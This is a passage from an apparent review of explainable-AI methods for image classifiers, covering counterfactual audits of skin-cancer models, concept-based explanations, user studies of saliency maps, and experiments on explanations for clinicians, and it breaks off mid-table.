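A swap can only use parts from another photograph, whereas a generative model can redraw the whole image with a darker patch, a rougher texture or a different colour balance. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue in *GANterfactual* that this approach particularly suits medical images, where the relevant information is often texture and structure rather than a separate object.

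The most thorough use of such images so far is probably DeGrave, Cai and colleagues' audit of skin cancer classifiers, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The team included the three researchers who had found the shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers. They examined how five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They considered saliency maps poorly suited to this task because some signs, such as several pigment colours or an irregular pigment network, overlap or are spread over the image.

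For each classifier, the researchers trained one generative model on close-up images taken with a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument) and one on ordinary clinical photographs, ten in all. Each model produced two versions of every original image, one intended to be classified as benign and the other as malignant. The researchers discarded pairs that had visible artefacts or did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold.

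Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of the remaining images without knowing which version was which. They said which of the two versions looked more like melanoma, then listed the attributes that differed. The researchers counted how often each attribute changed and in which direction.

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (Nature Biomedical Engineering, 2023) reports that darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference between paired images for every classifier, and dermatologists noted it in most pairs. Darker pigmentation usually went with a malignant output, which agrees with medical practice, except when the classifier ModelDerm was given dermatoscope images, a type it had not been trained on. Three of the classifiers also used irregular pigment networks in dermatoscope images, as dermatologists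 do. But classifiers also relied on the texture of the skin around the lesion and the colour balance of the photograph, both of which the paper describes as undesirable.

Colour balance has no specific location in an image, so a region map would probably have missed it. The dermatologists could describe it because they saw two versions of the same image side by side. The audit is therefore good evidence that counterfactuals can show what a classifier responds to, at least when the investigator has experts and plenty of time.

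The counts are harder to interpret as measures of how much each attribute affects the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues note that an attribute's frequency depends on how many images it could apply to, which changes the generative model tends to make, and how easily a dermatologist notices the change. Dermatologists might miss a subtle change that greatly affects the output.

### When a counterfactual misleads

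A program that may change any pixel can fool a classifier with meaningless patterns, as FGVis did without its safeguard. Goyal and colleagues avoid this by using parts of real photographs, while generative methods train a model to produce realistic images. In a recent example, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. A realistic image is easier to understand and less likely to change the label merely by looking unnatural.

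However, if every yellow head in the training photographs has a dark mask, a generator that produces realistic birds will tend to add or remove the two together. The picture will then look right without showing which of them a classifier uses. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* recommends that medical counterfactuals preserve legitimate correlations between a patient's features. That makes sense when the picture is meant to show a possible patient, but an auditor may need to break the same correlations to find a fault.

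A generated image often differs from the original in several ways. Suppose a lesion becomes lighter and the brown spots around it disappear. Both changes may have lowered the classifier's estimate of malignancy, but the image doesn't show how much each contributed or whether either alone would have been enough. Making one change at a time, as Nauta and colleagues did with their prototypes, is the direct way to find out.

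Some differences may have nothing to do with the classifier. A generator might sharpen every image it redraws, or might make the surrounding skin redder in malignant versions because the two went together in its own training data. DeGrave and colleagues compared the benign version with the malignant one instead of with the original, so that a change common to everything the generator produces would appear in both and cancel out. The redder skin would remain, because it appears in only one version, so they also changed the generator's training to make it alter an attribute only when doing so moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. An earlier version of their technique could alter irrelevant attributes too. This second safeguard depends on how well the training worked, so editing a suspicious attribute by hand and running the classifier again is still a useful check.

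### Many counterfactuals for one image

Even a faithful counterfactual shows only one way to change the label. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, try to list all the smallest ones. They define two kinds of explanation in terms of concepts:

- An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the label the same when the program erases all the others.
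- A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the label.

For the toy photograph, Model 2 has one abductive and one contrastive explanation, and both consist of the mask alone. Model 1 has two abductive explanations, since either the yellow or the mask is enough for class A. It has no contrastive explanation, because erasing both only produces a tie. These lists distinguish the models as clearly as the table of margins does. But "contrastive" has a weaker meaning here than in "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", because a change to any other label counts, not just a change to a named alternative.

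For real networks, Canizales and colleagues describe concepts in words and use CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to find a direction for each word in the classifier's activations. Checking whether a set of concepts guarantees a label would normally mean testing every combination of the other concepts, which is impossible with 200 or 300 of them. They avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label, so one run per set is enough. They report evidence for this assumption, but it is most doubtful for concepts that favour a rival class, like the yellow in Model 2, and these concepts often matter in a close decision.

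For one network's correctly labelled car photographs, the average number of contrastive explanations per image ranged from 3 to about 1,600, depending on the combination of search and erasure methods. Many explanations applied to only a few images. In most of the cases Canizales and colleagues studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image, and sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets did.

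A short list of common explanations is more practical than a thousand individual ones, but common explanations can still be strange. One of the five most widely applicable explanations for "ship" consisted of the concepts boat, sausage, wreck and sea. The classifier may respond to something that ships and sausages have in common, or the direction for "sausage" may also capture other things. The list doesn't show which, and a user who saw only "boat" and "sea" would have had no reason to consider either possibility.

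## Testing explanations on the tasks they are meant for

People use explanations to get something done, such as repairing a network or deciding whether to accept its answer. The most direct way to test an explanation is to give people that task and measure how well they do it with and without the explanation. Experiments on image classifiers have mostly used five kinds of task:

| Task | Question for the participant | What the participant needs to know about |
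|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Which label will the network give this new image? | The network |
| Spot a bias | Does the network rely on something it shouldn't? | The network, and what counts as proper evidence |
| Judge an output | Is this label right or wrong? | The subject, and how the network fails |
| Learn the task | Which species is this, without the network's help? | The subject |
| Rate the explanation | How satisfied are you, and how much do you trust the network? | Nothing that the experimenter can check |

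With the toy models, someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Model 1's map gives 3 points to the head and 0.5 to the reeds, which is enough to rule out a classifier that works mainly from the background. It isn't enough to predict the label of the same bird without its mask, because Model 2 has the same map and, unlike Model 1, would change its label. Someone with Model 1's whole formula can predict every label it gives, but still has to know about birds to judge whether a label is right. If the mask alone separates the two species, a beginner who studies Model 1 will learn to give the colour as much weight as the mask, even if the explanation is faithful.

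People can also judge outputs well without understanding the network. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, imagine heat maps that highlight punctuation whenever the output is wrong, so people could spot errors just by looking for highlighted punctuation. When people are asked to predict the network's output, an explanation that stays on the screen may reveal it.

### One test in three situations

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoid this problem by removing the explanations before the test. They count a person as understanding a classifier if that person can predict its output on new images. Their experiment has three rounds, each with two steps:

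1. The participant studies five images with the labels that the network gave them. Some groups also see a saliency map for each image.
2. The participant predicts the network's label for seven new images without maps, but can look back at the earlier examples.

The true labels never appear, since the question is what the network will answer and not what is in the picture. The measure, called utility, compares people who studied K images with explanations with people who studied the same images without them:

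Utility-K = (share of correct predictions with explanations) / (share of correct predictions without explanations)

A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall score combines the three rounds and is close to their average.

Colin and colleagues ran the test on three sets of images, each with two possible labels. The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, so participants had to discover a bias. The second classified leaves, which untrained people find difficult, so participants had to work out an unfamiliar strategy. The third set came from ImageNet, and the network had misclassified half of the images, so participants had to understand its failures.

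The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. After excluding uncooperative participants, they had eight groups of 30 for each set of images. Six groups saw maps from different methods, and one saw no explanations. The eighth was a control group, which saw maps that marked the visually striking parts of the photograph and had nothing to do with the classifier. The researchers included it to check whether any map at all would make people pay closer attention.

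The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the reported figures:

| Maps shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Input gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
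| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Maps helped most with the husky and wolf images, where participants only had to notice that the network used the background. Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34 on these images, meaning that people who had studied its maps made about a third more correct predictions than people who had studied no maps. Its patches are blurred, but they are probably precise enough to tell an animal from the snow around it.

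The result for leaves is harder to reconcile with the view that a map can't be used to answer a what-question. All six methods raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because participants saw up to 15 maps with the network's labels. Once they knew where to look, they could compare the leaves and find the property themselves. The control map hardly helped, so the location was useful only when it came from the classifier.

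On the ImageNet images, no method clearly improved on having no explanation. Grad-CAM, the best method for the biased classifier, had the lowest accuracy of all. Each figure in the table comes from only 30 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why none of the six methods clearly helped.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although a plain average of the three utility scores puts Grad-CAM slightly ahead, at 1.11 compared with 1.09. Neither average helps much in choosing a method, because the ranking changes so much between tasks. The maximum utility also differs, since perfect predictions would score 1.62 for huskies and wolves but only 1.33 for leaves, where people without maps already did fairly well.

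None of the faithfulness metrics in the study predicted when a map would help people. Measures of how complex a map looked, or how hard it was to identify what the network had responded to, were better at predicting failures. On the project's web page, Colin and colleagues conclude that more faithful or simpler maps are unlikely to solve the problem, and that users need to know "what" the network responded to as well as "where". The ImageNet result fits this conclusion but doesn't test it, because nobody in the experiment received "what" information.

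### Concepts on the same test

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) later used the same test for its concept-based method and reports a significant improvement on two of the three tasks. This is better evidence than most for concept explanations, because participants had to predict a network's behaviour and not just recognise a concept. However, several saliency methods had also raised accuracy on two tasks, so the number of tasks alone doesn't show that concepts work better than saliency maps. All four designers of the test are among the eight people who wrote *CRAFT*, so an independent repetition would be useful.

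One of the paper's examples shows how concepts might help explain a failure. A network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary saliency map shows only where the evidence was. CRAFT can draw a separate map for each concept and, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes, can split concepts into sub-concepts. In this photograph it located two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues describe as dirt and ski pants. They suggest that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow, and mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants. Their explanation is plausible and easy to test by editing the trousers, but a single example can't show that concepts generally help people understand failures better.

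### Noticing features without predicting outputs

Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict which of two labels a network would assign. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used a network that can detect 20 kinds of object, including several in the same photograph. They left it less accurate than the best networks of the time so that participants could learn about its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

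The 64 participants, who all had a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs, made up of six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half the participants saw LRP maps of these examples, and an overlapping half saw bar charts of the class scores, so some saw both and some saw neither. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they had to predict. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to.

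| | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Share of listed features that maps could highlight | 83.9% | 54.6% |

The maps had a large effect on what people noticed. People who saw the maps listed a horse's legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and its colour or the background less often. The improvement in people's predictions was much smaller and only just significant (p = 0.045). The maps didn't affect people's confidence, and the class scores had no significant effect on their predictions.

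Even the better group did poorly compared with always answering "yes, it will detect it". That answer would have been right 71% of the time, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants couldn't know this, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about when the network fails. Across all groups, they predicted 79% of the correct detections but only 47% of the false alarms and 37% of the misses. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%.

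Alqaraawi and colleagues offer several reasons why noticing a feature doesn't lead to a good prediction. A map doesn't show how far the score would fall if the feature were missing, or whether two features count only in combination. Maps of missed animals highlight very little, so they don't help people understand misses. Properties of the whole image, such as contrast, may affect the output without appearing on the map, and maps might even distract people from them. The researchers couldn't determine whether this happened. Participants had room for only two or three features per photograph, so they may have listed legs and tails and left out colour and background.

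The study used one network, one kind of map and two classes. It also included no photographs in which the network correctly detected nothing, so the figures for different kinds of output are only a rough guide.

### Convincing explanations of wrong outputs

Someone who relies on a classifier often wants to know whether to believe its label, which is a more practical question than what the network will do next. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues investigated this question in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Most of the tests used photographs of birds, because few participants could identify the species themselves, and the researchers hid the class names.

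One study compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have built-in explanations: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet scores each small region of an image separately and adds up the results, so its heat map shows exactly how much each region contributes to the class score.

In the agreement task, participants saw one output with its explanation and decided whether the output was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible outputs and picked the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the results for birds:

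| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs judged correct | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct output from four, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct output from four, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not reported | not reported |

Participants, including those in two similar studies with ImageNet photographs, found about 60% of the explanations for wrong outputs convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes, and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong outputs. The data don't show that explanations create this trust, because no group judged outputs without them. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for a judgment.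 People may accept about 60% of wrong outputs with or without explanations. It is safer to conclude that the explanations did little to warn participants that an output was wrong.

The paper summarises accuracy on the distinction task as about 40%, but accuracy varied greatly depending on whether the network was right. With Grad-CAM, participants picked the correct output 71% of the time when the network was right, and did about as well as guessing when it was wrong. On a separate question, they identified which output the network had chosen 69% of the time when it was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong. So the maps gave people some idea of the network's answer but didn't help them notice when it was wrong, which is when users most need help.

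The methods also rank differently on the two tasks. In the agreement task, ProtoPNet gave the largest gap between correct and wrong outputs, almost 20 percentage points, compared with 5 for Grad-CAM. In the distinction task, Grad-CAM did much better than ProtoPNet. A developer's conclusion about whether maps or prototypes are more useful could therefore depend on which test they ran. Part of the difference may come from the networks, since each prototype method has its own. The researchers also simplified the prototype explanations. Pilot participants found the full ProtoTree overwhelming, so participants in the main study saw the network's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves.

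BagNet's heat maps are faithful explanations, but they are hard to use. To find the network's output, participants only had to choose the heat map with the most red and least blue. They chose correctly 50% of the time when the network was right and 30% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart reliably. An exact explanation therefore doesn't help much if people have to add up small differences in colour to read it.

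People still wanted the explanations. They said they would prefer a classifier without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for study, and 10.9 for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered that rating to 3.5 after seeing their results.

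### When ratings, ability and metrics disagree

If people's ratings of an explanation tracked how well they perform with it, developers could save a lot of effort by just asking for ratings. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) checked this for three methods, using ratings, performance and mathematical metrics on the same maps. The analysis covered 166 participants, who were graduates in information or communication technology and each saw only one kind of map.

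In each of 12 trials, participants saw three ImageNet photographs of one class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of that class's images the network would label correctly and then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
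| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

The ratings of Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation did not differ significantly. Participants estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with the other two, and made fewer wrong predictions with it than with LIME. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical metrics, including deletion. Which method someone would choose therefore depends on whether they use ratings, participants' performance or mathematical metrics to compare them.

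Grad-CAM's advantage is small and may come partly from how the maps were displayed. Its maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, whereas LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. The original photograph appeared above every map, but with LIME and Guided Backpropagation people had to combine the two pictures in their heads. The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether any of the methods helped. An error rate of 37% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

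Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits in which faithfulness matters most, but warn that the evidence is inconclusive. Guided Backpropagation failed the 2018 randomisation tests, which justifies more caution than they advise. Good scores on deletion and similar metrics are weak grounds for trusting it in an audit.

They also examined whether the metrics predicted people's performance within each method. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for two of the three methods, as did higher scores on a measure of how much of the map falls on the object. For several other metrics, better scores went with worse estimates. These relationships are based on only 12 classes, so they may not hold for others.

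Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues hid everything in a photograph except the areas that a method had marked, and asked people to classify what was left. Grad-CAM's areas worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but poorly for single objects, while the reverse was true for XRAI, a method that marks connected regions. When other participants rated the same areas, their ratings followed a similar pattern. This is perhaps because they could check for themselves whether the visible part was enough to recognise the scene, which participants can't do when they rate their trust in a network.

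That experiment tested whether marked areas are informative to people, not whether maps help when the whole photograph is visible. Müller and colleagues cite two studies of that question, in which maps did not improve people's classifications. It made no difference whether the maps marked highly relevant or completely irrelevant areas. People who can already recognise the object have little use for a highlight, so these results are weaker evidence about tasks that people find difficult, such as telling similar birds apart.

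### Sketches instead of highlights

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the highlight with a drawing. It first predicts concepts in the photograph, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and uses them to predict the label. It then uses Grad-CAM to find where each concept appears, and draws the important lines in about two dozen strokes. A sketch can show the shape of a mouth as well as its location, so it gives some of the "what" information that a highlight lacks.

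The main experiment used photographs of faces with six expressions, such as "happy" and "disgusted". In the main test, the 176 participants saw each picture for 33 to 167 milliseconds, then named the expression and the facial movements it showed. They recognised the network's label much more often from the sketches than from saliency maps. At the shortest duration, they also did better with the sketches than with the original photographs, which may contain too much detail to take in so quickly. With slightly more time, they also recalled facial movements better from the sketches than from the other explanations.

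Participants saw the saliency maps without the photograph, which makes the comparison with the sketches less impressive. A coloured patch on a blank background can't show whether a mouth is smiling. People did better when the important parts of the photograph remained visible than with the map alone, but they still recalled facial movements better with the sketches.

A second problem is that the test could count a sketch as successful even when it made the network's error more convincing. The program adjusts its strokes so that the sketch matches both the photograph and the predicted label. If the network wrongly labels a face "angry", the sketch may look angrier than the face does. Participants would then name the network's label correctly, and the test would count this as success. Zhang and colleagues asked participants what expression the picture conveyed, not what the network would do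 with another face. They also did not test whether people could detect errors. They acknowledge that this matters for over-reliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

Ten people without medical training also looked for signs of melanoma in photographs of skin lesions, with different explanations drawn on top. They said the sketches helped them judge asymmetry and irregular borders but took longer to understand than a simple outline. These comments are useful for improving the design, but they are not enough to support the paper's claim that the sketches led to better diagnoses, because the study did not compare diagnostic accuracy.

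### What the experiments can't settle

Most of these participants were crowd workers or people with technical training, and they spent about 5 to 40 minutes on a network they would never use again. A developer who works with the same network for months could learn to read its maps much better. An expert might also learn more from a marked region than a crowd worker does, or might be more confident in a wrong guess about why the region mattered.

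The tasks are artificial in ways that affect the results. Hiding class names prevents people from using what they know about birds, but real users see the names and use that knowledge. Several experiments also included far more errors than a good classifier makes. A person who accepts most outputs does badly when half of them are wrong, but well when 95% are right. The experiments therefore show whether people can detect errors, but they give a poor estimate of how often people would be misled in practice.

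Few studies compare a region map with a finer explanation on the same task, and those that do usually also change something else. In HIVE, the prototypes and the Grad-CAM maps came from different networks. The students who used Structured Attention Graphs answered questions about hidden patches, which the graphs show directly. SketchXplain removed the photograph from behind the saliency map.

Finer-grained explanations can also fail. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial images in which the researchers knew which attributes biased the classifier. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people identify those attributes better than they could with no explanation.

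A fairer comparison would keep the network, the photographs and the background display the same, and ask a question whose answer depends on a property of the image rather than a location in it. For the toy bird, participants could study either region maps or separate amounts for the yellow and the mask, then predict the label of a bird without its mask. People with only the maps should do no better than guessing between Model 1 and Model 2. People with the finer explanation would do better only if they can use the amounts correctly, and BagNet's results suggest they may not.

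## What clinicians need from an explanation of a medical image

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to check chest X-rays for pneumonia, and two people look at its saliency maps. The engineer who maintains the classifier wants to know whether it relies on the lungs or on scanner labels, as some COVID-19 networks relied on letters in the corner of the image. The radiologist is looking at one patient's X-ray and must decide whether that patient has pneumonia.

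The engineer can look at many maps. *PulmoX-Net* reports such a check, in which clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray classifier. In 93% of them, the bright area lay at least partly on the lungs or chest, and 9% visibly marked an artefact, which an engineer would want to follow up. It would help the radiologist to know whether maps for wrong outputs look different, but the review doesn't show this because all 100 maps came from correct outputs.

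Saliency maps can also show an engineer how classifiers with similar accuracy differ. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) compared two classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81% and 80%. The average Grad-CAM value was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it for the first classifier, but only 4.1 times as high for the second. This gives an engineer a good reason to prefer the first classifier, but a dermatologist learns little about a particular lesion from either ratio.

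### When the hot spot is in the right place

Suppose a patient develops a cough after an operation. The classifier outputs "pneumonia", and the saliency map is bright over the base of the right lung, where the X-ray shows a hazy white area. The radiologist had already seen the haze. It could be pneumonia, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) or fluid, all of which can appear in the same place. The map shows that the haze affected the output, but not whether the classifier responded to the haze's texture, edge or density, or why "pneumonia" scored higher than "atelectasis".

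Chanda and colleagues call this an interpretability gap. Like the ornithologist shown a marked head, dermatologists who find a genuine sign of melanoma in the highlighted area can't be sure that the classifier used it. If they find nothing relevant there, they don't know what the output was based on. If the area contains both a genuine sign and something irrelevant, such as a ruler or a surgical skin mark, they can't tell which of the two affected the output. The radiologist would have the same problem if a tube lay across the hazy part of the lung.

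How much a well-placed hot spot should reassure the radiologist depends on how often wrong outputs have one too. Suppose that 70% of the classifier's outputs are right, and that the hot spot falls on the abnormal area for 90% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. Then

P(right | hot spot well placed) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.72

The map raises the probability that the output is right from 70% to only 72%. A badly placed hot spot would change the probability more, lowering it to 54%, but in this invented example it occurs in only 13% of cases.

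Sometimes the evidence for a diagnosis is something missing from the image. Radiologists recognise a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) partly by the absence of the normal lung pattern near the edge of the chest. A saliency map could mark that edge without showing that the missing pattern was what mattered.

Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, accept that heat maps are useful to developers but point out that experts don't explain images to one another this way. When they interviewed experts about interpreting images, one radiologist outlined several nodules on a chest X-ray to show their location. The radiologist then explained the diagnosis by adding that the nodules were dense, numerous and of varying size, which suggested a cancer that had spread.

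Pazzani and colleagues also tested the difference on 336 students who were learning to tell similar birds apart. After each guess, one group saw the correct answer with labelled arrows pointing to the distinguishing features. Another saw the correct answer with a heat map that the researchers had drawn by hand over the same features, and a third saw only the correct answer. The heat maps did not significantly reduce the number of attempts students needed for any pair of birds, but the labelled arrows did. Because both displays marked the same features, this is unusually direct evidence that showing a location alone may not be enough. However, the students were beginners, and a radiologist could often supply the label.

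### Validation or explanation

Some researchers argue that clinicians need well-tested classifiers more than they need explanations. Chanda and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues took this view, arguing that thorough internal and external validation (the latter uses data from outside the original source, such as other hospitals) can address doubts about reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. *To explain or not to explain?* similarly argues that clinicians would rather make good use of information from a trustworthy source than fully understand how the source produced it. It adds that explanations may make wrong outputs harder to recognise, and that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause.

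Validation alone gives only a classifier's average accuracy. If a classifier is correct for 90% of patients, a radiologist still can't tell from that figure whether it is wrong about today's patient. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* therefore argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate the conclusion. Chanda and colleagues also think that validation is important but not sufficient. However, an explanation adds little to the average unless it makes clinicians better at separating right outputs from wrong ones.

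Maps can also be defended as a way to help clinicians find things, regardless of what they reveal about the classifier's reasons. The evidence on this is mixed. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who weren't specialists in the task, and another in which localisation maps did not improve the detection of lung nodules. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* concerns a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. Radiologists found one type of explanation useful for checking individual lesions, but it didn't give them enough detail to judge why the system had assigned a particular stage.

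### How maps compare with radiologists' outlines

A saliency map can help someone find an abnormality only if it marks the right place. Researchers tested how well seven saliency methods do this on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients and covered ten kinds of finding, including fluid around the lungs and implanted devices. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings so that the maps could be compared with human performance.

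The main measure was intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them

If a map and a reference outline each cover 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers also measured the hit rate, or how often the map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline. For comparison, the three radiologists each chose a single point.

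Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but it was still worse than the radiologists, by an average of 24% on IoU and 29% on hit rate. For lung lesions, the gaps were 76% and 66%. The classifier was very good at recognising implanted devices (AUROC 0.97), yet the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. However, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on IoU for atelectasis and for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, and their highest average IoU for any finding was only 0.72.

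The maps were worse for findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped, so they may be least reliable for the small abnormalities that a reader is most likely to overlook. They were somewhat better when the classifier was more confident. These results are for maps averaged over many trained networks, and a single network's maps had lower IoU for all ten findings.

The benchmark can't show whether a poor match with the outline came from the classifier or the map. Its main results also cover only X-rays in which the finding was present, so they don't show what the maps look like for false alarms.

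### Four experiments with clinicians

Even an accurate map may not improve a diagnosis, and the way to find out is to test clinicians. The experiments below compared very different kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Participants | Images | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the abnormality | 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists | 8 chest X-ray cases | A typical example of the diagnosis |
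| Map, text, or both | 85 doctors and medical students | 80 chest X-rays | One another, and advice alone |
| Named signs with outlines | 116 clinicians | Close-up images of skin lesions | Advice alone |
| Written reasoning | 101 radiologists | 20 cases with CT or MRI images | Diagnosis alone, a list of diagnoses, and no AI |

In the box experiment, radiologists created the explanations by hand and the AI system was simulated. The experiment's designers called the boxes "local" explanations and the typical examples "global" ones, but the typical examples also explained a single output, much as a prototype does, rather than the system's behaviour over many images. Every participant saw one type of explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation.

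Kayser and colleagues used a real classifier with Grad-CAM maps and text explanations from a model trained on radiology reports. They chose the images so that 70% of the advice was correct. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, which is different from how faithful it was to the classifier.

The most detailed explanation in the table comes from Chanda and colleagues. Their classifier looks for recognised signs, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the lesion, and labels the lesion a melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. The explanation answers the what-question by naming the signs and the where-question by outlining them on the image. Chanda and colleagues also tested whether their explanations improved clinicians' decisions, which IAIA-BL's developers did not.

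The most recent experiment is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, and tested only written explanations, so it is evidence about how clinicians use written reasons, not about saliency maps.

### Does overall accuracy improve?

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the classifier's advice and 73.2% with advice and explanations. The advice helped, but the added gain from the explanations was not significant (p = 0.34). Kayser and colleagues also found no significant overall difference among advice alone, advice with saliency maps, advice with text explanations and advice with both.

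Spitzer and colleagues report a clearer benefit. Radiologists who received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only its diagnosis. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and they were correct more often (80% instead of 75%). Radiologists still did better with the reasoning in an analysis that adjusted for this. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses were right in every format or wrong in every format, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect of the reasoning. Radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94% with the reasoning and 96% with the list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction excludes the cases in which the AI's help could matter most, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit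 from the reasoning itself.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more encouraging result. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with help from an AI. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without (p = 0.010), but both groups had a detection rate of 90.4%. If the detection rate is the share of X-rays with lesions that they recognised, their accuracy on X-rays without lesions must have been about 77% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations would then have reduced false alarms without helping radiologists find more disease.

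In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the gain may come from reading the images a second time. The maps also showed the radiologists where the classifier had located the tumour, so the study can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of the AI's help.

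The 2026 experiment therefore doesn't settle whether explanations make clinicians more accurate, and the earlier experiments had conflicting results. The strongest evidence against a general benefit comes from Chanda and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues, because both compared explanations with the same classifier's advice given without them. Chanda and colleagues' result also counts against the idea that naming the property is enough.

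The benefit may depend on the clinician. Those with more experience examining lesions with a dermatoscope gained slightly more from Chanda and colleagues' explanations (correlation 0.2). Clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope had done best with the advice alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

An overall average can hide a gain on correct advice and a loss on wrong advice. In the box experiment, these were the shares of correct diagnoses:

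| | Box around the abnormality | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
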